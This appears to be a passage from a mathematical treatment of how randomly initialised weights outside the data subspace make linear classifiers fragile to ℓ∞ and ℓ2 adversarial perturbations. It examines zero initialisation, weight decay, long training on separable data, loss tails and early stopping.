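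The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks are nearly the same perturbation measured in two ways. Changing m coordinates by ε each gives a Euclidean length of ε√m, which is 1.25 times the length of the best ℓ2 attack for every s and m. With s = m^(−1/2), extra dimensions therefore help an adversary who faces a limit on each coordinate, but not one who faces a limit on total Euclidean length. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, found the same gap between the norms in simulations with random projections of a fixed vector, where the ℓ1 norm was about 0.8√m times the ℓ2 norm and m was the full dimension. They stated this as a conjecture, but a factor of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 is expected for any vector that points in a random direction.

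### Attacks that also use the data subspace

The formulas above cover only attacks on the off-subspace coordinates. An adversary can also change the coordinates in the data subspace, so the actual distance to the decision boundary is smaller. If β is the part of the weights on that subspace, the distance is M/(‖β‖₁ + ‖α‖₁) under ℓ∞ and M/√(‖β‖₂² + ‖α‖₂²) under ℓ2.

Suppose w∗ = (1, 1, 1, 1) on the four coordinates the data use, with M = 4 and β = w∗. Without off-subspace weights, the boundary is at ℓ∞ distance 1 and ℓ2 distance 2. Adding 10,000 off-subspace starting weights with s = 0.01 reduces the ℓ∞ distance by 95%, to 0.048, but the ℓ2 distance by only about 11%, to 1.79.

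With s = 1/m, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.83 for every m. The 5.0 in the table is no longer the smallest successful attack, because the weights that carry the signal matter more than those left over from initialisation. Reducing s further can raise the distance by at most 0.17.

### The functional margin and the scale of the weights

The size of a successful attack is proportional to M, which depends on training through β. Anything that makes β longer without changing α makes the classifier harder to attack through the unused coordinates. Logistic loss makes β longer than exponential loss does, because its limit is twice as large. Cleaner data also make β longer. Under exponential loss, β converges to w∗/σ², so reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 raises the typical margin from 4 to 16 and makes the required attack four times as large.

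M also differs between inputs. In the running example, about half of the inputs have margins above 4, so attacks of the sizes in the table flip the classifier's predictions only for the other half.

The size of a successful attack depends only on the ratio between the trained and untrained parts of the weight vector. Multiplying the whole trained vector by a constant scales M and α equally, so the attack size stays the same. Dividing only the starting weights by 10 and retraining does change it. In the case m = 10,000, s = 0.01, gradient descent brings β back to w∗, so M is 4 again, but ‖α‖₁ falls from 80 to 8 and the ℓ∞ attack needs ε = 0.5 instead of 0.05.

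The units of the inputs also affect this ratio. Ribeiro and Schön show that dividing the inputs by η and multiplying the weights by η has the same effect on the adversarial error as multiplying the allowed perturbation by η. A value of ε therefore means little unless the scale of the inputs is known. Rescaling the inputs and retraining from the same s changes β but not α. Suppose an image classifier is trained on pixel values from 0 to 255, and again on the same values divided by 255. Both versions converge to the same scores on clean images, so the same ε flips the prediction in each, but it is a 255 times smaller fraction of the pixel range in the first version. Training on raw pixel values is thus equivalent to training on the scaled values from initial weights 255 times as large.

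### Starting at zero

Starting from w(0) = 0 removes the off-subspace attack under gradient descent, though not under every adaptive method. Zero initialisation does not harm the training of a linear model, because the loss is convex and β can reach the minimum from any starting point. A ReLU network with hidden layers cannot be trained from all-zero weights, because every weight would have a gradient of zero.

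Theoretical work on linear classifiers often assumes that training starts from zero weights. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) does so to simplify the analysis, and mentions in a footnote that in practice people often start from a small random vector. Robustness guarantees proved for a zero start leave out the contribution of α, so they do not automatically apply to ordinary gradient descent from a random start.

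Someone who has already trained a classifier from a random start can get the same result by removing the off-subspace part of its weights. Dobriban and colleagues prove that this kind of change cannot raise the label-based adversarial risk when the data occupy only the first coordinates. For any classifier, linear or not, they set the remaining input coordinates to zero before classifying. This works because any attack that fools the new classifier also fools the old one once the changes to the unused coordinates are dropped. They state the result for every norm, but this argument needs a norm that does not grow when some coordinates are set to zero, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

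The result does not extend to ℓ∞ attacks when the data subspace is at an angle to the coordinate axes. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) contains a theorem that projecting a linear classifier's weights onto the data subspace never reduces its robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. The theorem has counterexamples if robustness means distance to the decision boundary. For example, projecting the weights (1, 0, 0) onto the subspace x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ = 0 gives (5/6, 1/3, −1/6). This leaves the score of every input in the subspace unchanged but raises the ℓ1 norm of the weights from 1 to 4/3, so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary falls by a quarter.

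Gradient descent from zero would return a weight vector like the projected one, with no off-subspace part, even though a suitable off-subspace part would make it more robust. Starting from random weights does not help, because random off-subspace weights do not tend to cancel the entries of β, and they reduce the distance to the decision boundary once they dominate the ℓ1 norm.

### Starting smaller

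A smaller random start reduces α in proportion. To make every off-subspace ℓ∞ attack on an input of margin M need at least some chosen size ε₀, s must satisfy

s ≤ M / (0.80·m·ε₀).

For M = 4 and ε₀ = 0.5, this gives s ≤ 0.001 when m = 10,000 and s ≤ 0.00001 when m is a million. These limits are 10 and 100 times smaller than m^(−1/2), so the necessary reduction relative to m^(−1/2) grows as √m. The limit can be set without knowing the dimension of the data subspace, because replacing m with d makes it stricter. The margin is harder to allow for because training determines it, and the limit on s has to be set before training.

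For two-layer networks, Melamed and colleagues suggest lowering the variance of the initial first-layer weights from 1/d to about 1/d², which corresponds to s = 1/m in the table. Their analysis covers ℓ2 attacks, and for these that reduction is more than enough to keep the size of a successful attack from shrinking as the dimension grows.

As s decreases, the label-based adversarial risk falls smoothly to its value at α = 0. The reference-based risk is zero when α is exactly zero and the trained classifier makes the same predictions as the reference, but it does not approach zero as α shrinks. For any nonzero α, an adversary can move an input almost to the reference's boundary along the data coordinates, then push the trained classifier's score past zero by perturbing the unused coordinates, without changing the reference's prediction.

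With w∗ = (1, 1, 1, 1), σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the reference-based ℓ∞ risk approaches 15.7% as s goes to zero, but is 0% at s = 0. The limit of 15.7% is the share of inputs within ε of the reference's boundary. The jump is an artefact of the definition, since a classifier with s = 10⁻¹² is practically the same as one with s = 0. Reference-based risk is therefore a poor measure of the benefit of a smaller initialisation when many inputs lie near the reference's boundary.

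### Penalising the weights

An ℓ2 penalty of strength λ (weight decay) multiplies α by 1 − ηλ at each step, so α halves in about 69,000 steps when ηλ = 0.00001. If β has already converged, the size of the off-subspace attack doubles over the same period.

When m = 10,000 and s = 0.01, the off-subspace ℓ∞ attack starts at size 0.05, and raising it to 1 takes about 300,000 steps at this rate. Reducing α from its level at s = m^(−1/2) to its level at s = 1/m takes about 460,000 steps when m = 10,000 and 690,000 when m is a million. The number of steps grows only logarithmically with the dimension, but a training run of 50,000 steps is still too short, since it shrinks α by only 39%.

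Step sizes that decrease during training can keep α from decaying to zero, because the total decay depends on λ times the sum of all the step sizes. If ηλ starts at 0.00001 and the step size halves every 10,000 steps, this product never exceeds 0.2, and α keeps at least about 82% of its starting size however long training continues.

The penalty also shortens β, though in the Gaussian model the effect is small. With squared loss, ‖w∗‖₂ = 2 and σ = 1, the limit on the data subspace is 2w∗/(10 + λ). A penalty of λ = 0.01 reduces the margin by 0.1%, and even λ = 10 halves it, while α goes to zero in both cases. When the data vary more in some directions than in others, a strong penalty also changes the direction of β and can reduce accuracy.

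This use of weight decay predates research on adversarial examples. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that it suppresses irrelevant components of the weight vector in a linear model trained on squared error. When many weight vectors fit the data equally well, the data provide no basis for choosing among them. Any penalty λ, however small, makes the part of the weights outside the span of the training inputs decay as e^(−λt) in continuous time, and training eventually selects the shortest of those vectors.

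Krogh and Hertz showed that when the targets have no noise, the shortest solution is on average the most accurate on new inputs. With noisy targets, the best λ equals the variance of the noise divided by the mean square of the true weights. Any positive λ will remove the irrelevant components, given enough time.

### Fewer samples than dimensions

If there are n training samples in d dimensions and n is smaller than d, the samples span at most n dimensions, even when the population they come from spans the whole space. The weights then keep their starting values in at least d − n directions. Chen and colleagues ran experiments with 50 samples in up to 1,000 dimensions. At 1,000 dimensions, ordinary gradient descent from a random start would leave at least 950 directions untrained.

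Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call these directions the frozen subspace. Unlike the unused coordinates of Theorem 7, they affect ordinary predictions, because new inputs vary along them. The starting weights in this subspace add α·x to the score of a new input x. If the inputs have noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, this term is noise with standard deviation about σs√(d − n).

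Let d = 10,000, n = 2,500 and σ = 1. To isolate the effect of the starting weights, suppose that the trained part alone gives margins with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and so an error of 2.3%. Starting weights with s = 0.01 add noise of standard deviation 0.87 and raise the error to 3.3%. With s = 0.1, the noise has standard deviation 8.7 and the error is 33%. Large starting weights therefore have a clear effect here, although they would not show in the accuracy figures of Theorem 7.

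At s = 0.01, though, accuracy is still a poor indicator of the classifier's fragility. The frozen part of the weights points in a random direction and has Euclidean length s√(d − n), so its ℓ1 norm is about 0.80·s·√(d(d − n)), or 69 in this example. An ℓ∞ attack against it needs an ε of only 0.058 to change the predicted class of an input with margin 4.

The true weights can have a component in the frozen directions, so the reference classifier may use those directions too. But an attack matched to the signs of random starting weights has almost no systematic effect on the reference's score. With ‖w∗‖₂ = 2, it typically changes that score by about 0.12, compared with a typical score of 4. The attack therefore counts under the reference-based definition for nearly all the inputs it flips. A classifier trained on too few samples can be fragile in the way Theorem 7 describes even when the population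 does not lie in a subspace.

Advani and colleagues calculated the effect on accuracy for linear regression. In their model a "teacher" with random weights of variance τ² generates noisy targets, and gradient descent trains a "student" on them by squared error, from random weights of variance s². The inputs have an average squared length of one. In a frozen direction, the student's weight and the teacher's weight are independent random numbers, so their squared difference averages τ² + s². A fraction 1 − n/d of the directions is frozen, and together they contribute

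(τ² + s²)(1 − n/d)

to the test error, however long training lasts.

With half as many samples as dimensions and τ = 1, this contribution is 0.5 for s = 0, 0.505 for s = 0.1 and 1.0 for s = 1. Initialising at zero removes the s² term but not the τ² term, which comes from the parts of the teacher's weights that the sample gives no information about.

*Minnorm training* (2018) also found that test error under gradient descent grows with the scale of the starting weights in this setting. It proposes a training method that searches for the smallest weights that fit the data. In a linear model, the method's test error was the same for every initialisation scale and eventually matched that of a model whose frozen weights had all been set to zero by hand.

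More data also help, unlike in Theorem 7. If the population spans all d dimensions, each new sample removes one frozen direction until n reaches d. If the population lies in a k-dimensional subspace, k samples are generally enough to span it, and further samples leave the other d − k directions frozen.

A zero start or a weight penalty does not remove all the ℓ∞ fragility that comes from having few samples. The trained part of the weights is a combination of n noisy inputs, so it is spread over all d coordinates. Ribeiro and Schön studied the shortest weight vector that fits the training data in linear regression, which is what gradient descent from zero finds. For features with equal variance in every direction and n < d, its squared Euclidean length is approximately

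r²·n/d + v/(d/n − 1),

where r is the length of the true weight vector and v is the variance of the noise in the targets. With n = 100 and r = v = 1, increasing d from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the ℓ2 norm from 0.46 to 0.14. The ℓ1 norm, at about 0.80√d times as much, barely moves, from 11.6 to 11.3. The extra dimensions reduce the damage from an ℓ2 attack of a given size to less than a third, but give almost no protection against ℓ∞ attacks.

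Dividing the inputs by √d to keep their Euclidean length constant changes the comparison. The ℓ1 norm of the weights then grows as √d, and Ribeiro and Schön found that the adversarial risk under a fixed ℓ∞ perturbation grew with the number of features. Part of this growth comes from the choice of units, because each coordinate shrinks by a factor of √d while ε stays the same.

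## Whether longer training removes the effect of the starting weights

Suggala and colleagues proved that gradient descent never changes the off-subspace weights α. This seems to contradict a theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). The theorem applies to separable training data, meaning that some linear classifier labels all of the data correctly. On such data, gradient descent on logistic loss approaches the same direction from every starting point, so random starting weights should stop mattering after enough training.

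Both theorems are correct. On separable data, the trained weights β grow without limit while α, the part left from the starting weights, stays the same size, so α is a shrinking share of the weight vector. But β grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Depending on the dimension and the initialisation scale, α may become harmless after a few steps or only after more than 10³⁴ steps.

### The limit on separable data

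The theorem covers smooth, decreasing losses whose slope shrinks like e^(−z) at large functional margins z, as the slopes of logistic and exponential loss do. For any separable training set, any start and any small enough fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training input a functional margin of at least 1. It points in the maximum-margin direction, and its length is 1/γ, where γ is the smallest ℓ2 margin on the training data in that direction. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than ln ln t and stays bounded for almost every data set. The direction of w(t) therefore tends to that of ŵ.

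The proof uses a vector v that gives every training input a positive margin. At any finite w, the inner product of v with the gradient is a sum of negative terms, so the gradient is never zero. But gradient descent with a small step size drives the gradient towards zero, so the weights must grow to infinity.

As the margins grow, the inputs with the smallest margins dominate the updates. An input with margin 20 contributes about 1/22,000 as much as an input with margin 10. Late in training, nearly every update is a positive combination of the support vectors, the inputs closest to the boundary. A direction built this way meets the optimality conditions of the maximum-margin problem, so it is the direction of ŵ.

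Because ŵ is a combination of training inputs, it lies in the data subspace, so the off-subspace weights are in ρ(t). For almost every data set whose support vectors span the data, Soudry and colleagues also derived an equation for the limit of ρ(t). The equation determines the part of the limit inside the data subspace without using the starting weights. In that case, only α remains from the random start.

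In Theorem 7 the two Gaussian classes overlap, so β stops growing once it reaches the finite minimiser of the expected loss. Suggala and colleagues mention separable data as another setting where many classifiers are equally accurate, but they do not prove a version of the theorem for it.

The limit also depends on the optimiser. In a two-dimensional example, Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million epochs without reaching the maximum-margin direction. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues found in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) that AdaGrad's limiting direction depends on the starting point and the step size, even for losses of this kind.

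### The number of steps needed

Suppose the training set has one input, (1, 1, 1, 1) in the coordinates the data use, with label +1, and its mirror image with label −1. Both always have the same functional margin z. With exponential loss and a step size of 1/4, each step of gradient descent changes it to

z(t+1) = z(t) + e^(−z(t)).

In continuous time this becomes dz/dt = e^(−z), with solution z = ln(t + e^(z(0))). From a start near zero, the margin after t steps is therefore about ln t. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε on m unused coordinates lowers the margin by ε‖α‖₁, so it fails only after about

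t = exp(ε‖α‖₁) ≈ exp(0.80·ε·s·m)

steps. The table gives this number for ε = 0.1.

| Initialisation scale s | m = 100 | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| m^(−1/2) | 2 | 3,000 | 4 × 10³⁴ |
| m^(−1/4) | 12 | 4 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁰⁹⁶ |

With s = m^(−1/2), training removes this attack quickly when m is 10,000, but effectively never when m is a million, because that would take 4 × 10³⁴ steps. About nine steps are enough for a 28-by-28-pixel image, which has at most 784 unused coordinates. Halving s reduces the number of steps needed to its square root, so 4 × 10³⁴ becomes 2 × 10¹⁷.

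Extending an ordinary training run helps little. After 50,000 steps, the margin in the example is about 10.8, and the smallest successful attack on the unused coordinates has size 0.14 for m = 10,000 and 0.014 for m = 1,000,000. Training 100 times as long increases the margin and these attack sizes by only 43%.

The Euclidean angle between w and the maximum-margin direction is a poor measure of this fragility. With s = m^(−1/2), α has Euclidean length 1 for every m, and after 3,000 steps β has length 4, so w is within 14 degrees of the maximum-margin direction. But with a million unused coordinates, an attack with ε = 0.1 still moves the score by 80, ten times the margin. The attack fails only when the angle is below about 1.4 degrees.

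Weight decay works much faster here. With the earlier rate of ηλ = 0.00001, the margin in the example levels off at about 9.3. After about 215,000 steps, α has shrunk enough that the same attack moves the score by less than this margin.

### Constants left out of the estimate

The example uses a step size and inputs for which the margin is almost exactly ln t. In general the number of steps also has a factor in front of the exponential. If every training input is a support vector with equal weight in ŵ, the equation for the limit of ρ(t) gives

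t ≈ exp(ε‖α‖₁) / (ηγ²).

The factor 1/(ηγ²) is 1 in the example. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 it is 1,000, so the 3,000 steps become 3 million. A larger step size reduces this factor but does not change the exponential. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the convergence result to any constant step size, including those large enough to make the loss oscillate, but the rate is still 1/ln t.

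Stating the condition in terms of the training loss avoids most of these constants. In the example, the loss equals e^(−z), so the attack fails once the loss is below exp(−ε‖α‖₁). This threshold is 0.0003 for m = 10,000 and 2 × 10⁻³⁵ for m = 1,000,000.

The estimate also leaves out attacks on the coordinates that the data use. These lower the margin by a further ε‖ŵ‖₁ ln t, so the full ℓ∞ attack fails after about

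t = exp(ε‖α‖₁ / (1 − ε‖ŵ‖₁))

steps. In the example ‖ŵ‖₁ is 1, and the numbers for ε = 0.1 rise from 3,000 to 7,000 and from 4 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³⁸. If ε is at least 1/‖ŵ‖₁, no amount of training is enough, because the maximum-margin direction is itself vulnerable to attacks of that size.

The estimate applies to support vectors. For a new input with half their margin, the number of steps is squared, to more than 8 million instead of 3,000. The estimate also leaves out changes in α during training, which occur if the data vary slightly outside the subspace.

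### Losses and data for which β stops growing

Longer training reduces the relative effect of α only if β keeps growing. For four cases with m = 10,000 and s = 0.01, the table gives the smallest ε for which an ℓ∞ attack on the unused coordinates succeeds.

| Training data and loss | Margin after long training | Smallest successful ε |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping Gaussian classes with ‖w∗‖₂ = 2 and σ = 1, exponential loss | typically 4 | 0.05 |
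| Separable, hinge loss | smallest is about 1 | 0.013 |
| Separable, squared loss with an exact fit | exactly 1 | 0.013 |
| Separable, logistic or exponential loss | about ln t | 0.12 after 10,000 steps, 0.17 after a million |

If the classes overlap in the training set, more training has no effect once β has converged. Overlap in the population does not guarantee overlap in the training set. Theorem 7 assumes training on the expected loss, which amounts to unlimited data. With finite data, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of k or fewer training inputs in general position in a k-dimensional subspace. The training set is then separable, so β grows without limit under logistic loss even if the classes overlap in the population.

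Under hinge loss, training stops once every training input reaches a margin of 1. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on hinge loss typically converges to a finite minimiser that depends on the starting weights. Both α and part of the random start inside the data subspace can therefore remain after training.

Lizama (2020), in *Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss*, changed the hinge loss so that the target margin rises by a fixed amount whenever every training input has reached it, which lets training continue. For linear classifiers on separable data, Lizama proved that the smallest ℓ2 margin approaches its maximum at a rate of n/t, where n is the number of training inputs. The weights grow in proportion to t, so the share of α falls as 1/t instead of 1/ln t. The proof assumes that the support vectors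 span the space and that each rise in the target is large enough relative to the step size.

Squared loss, (1 − z)², also penalises margins above 1, so β cannot keep growing and make α small by comparison. Gunasekar and colleagues show that when several weight vectors fit the data exactly, gradient descent converges to the one closest to the starting weights in Euclidean distance. Changing α would increase that distance without improving the fit, so the closest solution leaves α unchanged.

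### Heavier tails make the start fade faster

Logistic and exponential loss give different limits on overlapping data, but on separable data they lead to the same direction at the same logarithmic rate. On separable data, the direction and rate depend on the tail of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope vanishes at large margins.

Nacson and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction for a broad family of losses whose slope vanishes faster than any power of z, under some conditions on the convergence of the weights and gradients. It need not converge to that direction if the slope vanishes only as a power of z, because inputs far from the boundary then never become negligible. In *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* (2019), Ji and Telgarsky proved that for losses with these polynomial tails, the weights still grow without limit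 and their direction converges to the solution of a different optimisation problem.

Among the tails that Nacson and colleagues analysed, exponential ones converge fastest to the largest ℓ2 margin at a fixed step size. Diluting α, however, depends only on how fast β grows, and a heavier tail makes β grow faster because it gives larger gradients at large margins. For the two-input example in continuous time, the time to reach margin z is the integral of 1/|φ′(u)| from 0 to z. An attack with ε = 0.1 requires margins of 8 and 80 for m = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000, respectively.

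| Size of the slope at margin z ≥ 0 | Steps to reach margin 8 | Steps to reach margin 80 | Limiting direction in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−z²) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷⁷⁷ | maximum-margin |
| e^(−z), as in exponential loss | 3,000 | 6 × 10³⁴ | maximum-margin |
| e^(−√z) | 64 | 120,000 | maximum-margin |
| 1/(1 + z)² | 240 | 180,000 | usually another |

The last row corresponds to a loss of 1/(1 + z) for positive margins z and 1 − z for negative ones. This loss is convex and calibrated, so it is as valid a surrogate as logistic loss. It removes the off-subspace attack in 180,000 steps, whereas exponential loss needs more than 10³⁴, but it may end with a smaller ℓ2 margin on the data subspace.

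### Step sizes that grow as the loss falls

Convergence is logarithmic because the gradient vanishes, so larger steps late in training can speed it up. Nacson and colleagues divided each gradient by the current loss and used step sizes proportional to 1/√(t+1). For exponential loss, this improves the convergence of the ℓ2 margin from 1/ln t to ln t/√t. Ji and Telgarsky divided by the loss without shrinking the steps and proved a rate of ln(n)/t, compared with a tight rate of ln(n)/ln(t) for ordinary gradient descent with constant step sizes. Their general bound on the error in direction contains a term proportional to the length of the starting vector divided by the sum of the rescaled step sizes, so if the starting vector is twice as long, the sum must be twice as large to make that term equally small.

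In the two-input example, dividing the step by the loss changes the update from z + e^(−z) to z + 1, so the margin reaches 8 in 8 steps and 80 in 80 steps. With the shrinking steps of Nacson and colleagues, scaled to start at the same size, reaching those margins takes 22 and about 1,660 steps. For a million unused coordinates, training takes 80 steps with division by the loss and more than 10³⁴ without it.

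Experiments on neural networks show a similar acceleration. Lyu and Li (2019) trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. With a constant learning rate, the margin divided by the appropriate power of the weight norm reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. With a learning rate that rose as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, and the training loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. They also found that longer training noticeably improved robustness to ℓ2 perturbations on both training and test images. That improvement may come from a better weight direction as well as from the starting weights becoming a smaller share of the total, and it is not evidence about ℓ∞ attacks.

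Larger steps do not help when the classes overlap in the training set, because β then has a finite limit regardless of how quickly it converges.

### Starting from large weights

A classifier trained on one task often becomes the starting point for another, so its initial weights can be large and point in the wrong direction for the new task. *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization* (Xiao and Jia, 2026) studies this case for logistic loss on separable data. The starting weights are Ru₀ + e_R, where u₀ is a fixed vector, R is a large scale and e_R is an error that becomes negligible relative to R as R grows. Prolonged training on an earlier separable task produces weights of this form, with u₀ as that task's maximum-margin direction.

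Training then has two stages. In the first, some training inputs have large negative margins. The slope of the logistic loss on these inputs is close to −1, so each changes the weights by almost the same amount at every step, and correcting them takes a number of steps proportional to R. In the second, all margins are positive and the slopes are exponentially small, so the inputs with the smallest margins determine the direction in which the weights move. When several inputs tie for the smallest margin, the weights move along the shortest vector that is a weighted average of those inputs, each multiplied by its label.

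Xiao and Jia proved that the weights divided by R follow a path of finitely many straight segments, after a change of time scale in each stage. On any fixed stretch of the path, the error is at most a constant times

‖e_R‖/R + 1/√R,

and the second term improves to ln(2 + R)/R under a standard limit on the step size. In 40 random problems with five inputs in three dimensions, the median error fell from 0.185 at R = 5 to 0.037 at R = 80.

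In one of Xiao and Jia's examples, the two training inputs, multiplied by their labels, are (2, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and the starting weights are R(−1, −1/5, 1). Both inputs are zero in the third coordinate, so the third weight stays at R throughout training. Xiao and Jia then measured the loss on an evaluation input that, multiplied by its label, is (−0.4, 1, −0.08). The table shows the weights and margins during training, divided by R.

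| Point in training | First two weights | Smallest training margin | Evaluation margin | Evaluation margin without the third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1, −0.2) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Second input corrected | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.8 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Both inputs corrected | (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Training margins equal | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| End | (1.68, 0.84) | 3.36 | 0.088 | 0.168 |

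The classifier labels the evaluation input correctly at the start and end of training but incorrectly in between, where the loss peaks at about R/25. Without the third coordinate, the margin would stay positive throughout. The value −0.08 in that coordinate acts like a small perturbation of a clean input, and it causes a misclassification only in the middle of training. Longer training can therefore make a particular perturbation more effective before making it less effective.

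The wrong predictions can also last a long time. The evaluation margin is negative while the smallest training margin is between 0.6R and 1.6R, which is from roughly step e^(0.6R) to step e^(1.6R). For R = 20 and a step size near 1, the wrong predictions begin after about 10⁵ steps and end after more than 10¹³.

The peak can also occur without an untrained coordinate. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Xiao and Jia started from the maximum-margin classifier for 3s and 8s and trained on 32 images of 5s and 6s. At R = 80, the loss on the 3s and 8s peaked at 0.0357R, or about 2.9, close to the predicted 0.0356R. These results are for loss on fixed inputs rather than adversarial risk, but they show that the limiting direction can describe the classifier poorly partway through training.

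### The case for stopping early

Practitioners often stop training when the loss on a validation set starts to rise. Soudry and colleagues proved that on separable training data the validation loss under logistic loss eventually grows at least as fast as ln t if the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies even one validation input. The loss on that input rises as the weights grow, even if the error rate is falling. In their experiment with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the validation loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at epoch 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend monitoring the error rate instead. For a linear classifier on data in a subspace, neither measure can detect α.

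Longer training does not always improve the error rate. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied Gaussian inputs with noisy labels drawn from a logistic model. The inputs vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so the training set is separable even though the population is not separable. Gradient descent starts from zero rather than random weights, so α does not appear in their results.

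Wu and colleagues proved that with a well-chosen stopping time, the expected logistic loss approaches its minimum as the sample size n grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If training continues indefinitely, the expected logistic loss goes to infinity and the error in the predicted probabilities stays above a positive constant. For a class of sparse problems, they also proved that, with high probability, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error rate of at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). Such a classifier needs exponentially many samples to get close to the best error rate, while early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many. The stopping time in these guarantees depends on the true weights, so a practitioner could not use it directly.

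Their reasons for stopping early conflict with using long training to dilute α. Accurate probabilities require the score to match the log-odds of the label, which are small when labels are noisy. Suppose the true score has standard deviation 1 and the classifier reproduces it exactly on clean inputs. With 10,000 unused coordinates and random starting weights of scale 0.01, an ℓ∞ attack of ε = 0.025 moves the score by 2 and can flip about 95% of predictions. Further training would increase the margins on the training inputs by fitting the noise in their labels.

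Starting from zero (α = 0) or removing the off-subspace weights after training avoids this conflict, so the stopping time can be chosen for accuracy. An explicit ℓ2 penalty also works, but early stopping alone does not, even though the two are closely related. Wu and colleagues proved that, from a zero start and with a small enough step size η, gradient descent after t steps is within 45 degrees of the minimiser with penalty λ = 1/(ηt), and that their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. This relation can break down from a random start, because the penalised minimiser has no off-subspace weights while early-stopped gradient descent keeps all of them.

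## Data that vary only slightly outside a subspace

Gradient descent keeps the off-subspace weights exactly fixed only if every training input lies in the subspace. Real images vary slightly outside it. Melamed and colleagues measured this variation in two standard image datasets with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and ranks them by variance.

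| Data set | Dimensions | Directions holding 90% of the variance | Directions holding 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |

In CIFAR-10, the first 98 directions each hold 0.92% of the variance on average, and the last 2,856 each hold about 0.0018%. The standard deviation along a typical leading direction is therefore about 23 times that along a typical trailing one. For MNIST, the ratio is about 11.

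Melamed and colleagues take these figures as a sign that projecting the images onto a much smaller subspace loses little information, though their proofs still assume an exact subspace so that the off-subspace weights stay fixed. But variance is a poor guide to what a classifier needs, since two classes that look alike in the leading directions may differ in a direction where the data vary only slightly.

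Another drawback of splitting the directions into two groups is that the risks from attacks on each group do not add up to the total risk. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2022) gives an extreme example. All the data lie on a line segment in a plane and have the same label, and the decision boundary comes close to the segment at n narrow places. Attacks along the segment never succeed, and attacks perpendicular to it succeed on only 1/n of the inputs. But when n is large enough, a diagonal attack of the same size succeeds on every input. A linear classifier's flat boundary rules out such an extreme case. If its weights on the two groups have equal Euclidean length, a diagonal ℓ2 attack needs to be only 71% as large as an attack on either group alone.

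### How variance sets the speed of learning

Let v be the weight vector that minimises the loss, and let h be the average curvature φ″ of the surrogate over the data. Treat h as constant, and suppose the inputs have mean square σᵢ² along direction i and are uncorrelated across directions. Near the minimum, the expected loss is then approximately

L(v) + (h/2) Σᵢ σᵢ² (wᵢ − vᵢ)².

Each gradient descent step multiplies the error wᵢ − vᵢ by 1 − ηhσᵢ², so the error shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance. A larger step size η would speed up convergence in every direction, but if ηhσᵢ² exceeds 2 in any direction, the error there grows instead of shrinking. The largest variance σ∥² therefore limits the step size for all the weights, including those in directions with a much smaller variance σ⊥².

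Suppose ηhσ∥² = 0.1. Reducing the error to 1% of its starting value takes 44 steps in the direction with the largest variance. In a direction where the standard deviation is 10 times smaller, it takes about 4,600 steps, and where it is 100 times smaller, about 460,000.

### Directions that carry no information about the label

If a low-variance direction is useless for classification, its best weight is zero and training only has to remove the random starting weight. The noise then acts like a weight penalty of strength λ = hσ⊥². In the earlier example, with 10,000 off-subspace dimensions, s = 0.01 and a margin of 4, an attack on those dimensions initially needs ε = 0.05. With ηhσ∥² = 1 and σ∥/σ⊥ = 100, the starting weights halve about every 6,900 steps, and raising the required ε to 1 takes about 30,000 steps. With σ∥/σ⊥ = 1,000, it takes about 3 million steps.

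On separable data the curvature h also fades, because φ″ shrinks as the margins grow. Take the earlier two-input example with exponential loss, where the inputs have length 2, and add noise of standard deviation 0.01 to each unused coordinate. In continuous time, the expected loss then gives

α ∝ exp(−σ⊥² z/4),

where z is the margin. The starting weights halve only when the margin reaches about 28,000, whatever the step size. Training can still dilute them by making the other weights longer, but it practically never removes them.

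These calculations assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, the noise in a useless direction correlates slightly with the labels by chance, and training fits that correlation. Under squared loss with n inputs, the fully trained weight on a useless direction has a standard deviation of about

τ/(σ⊥√n),

where τ is the typical size of the remaining error in the score. A smaller σ⊥ makes this worse, since it takes a larger weight to exploit a fainter correlation.

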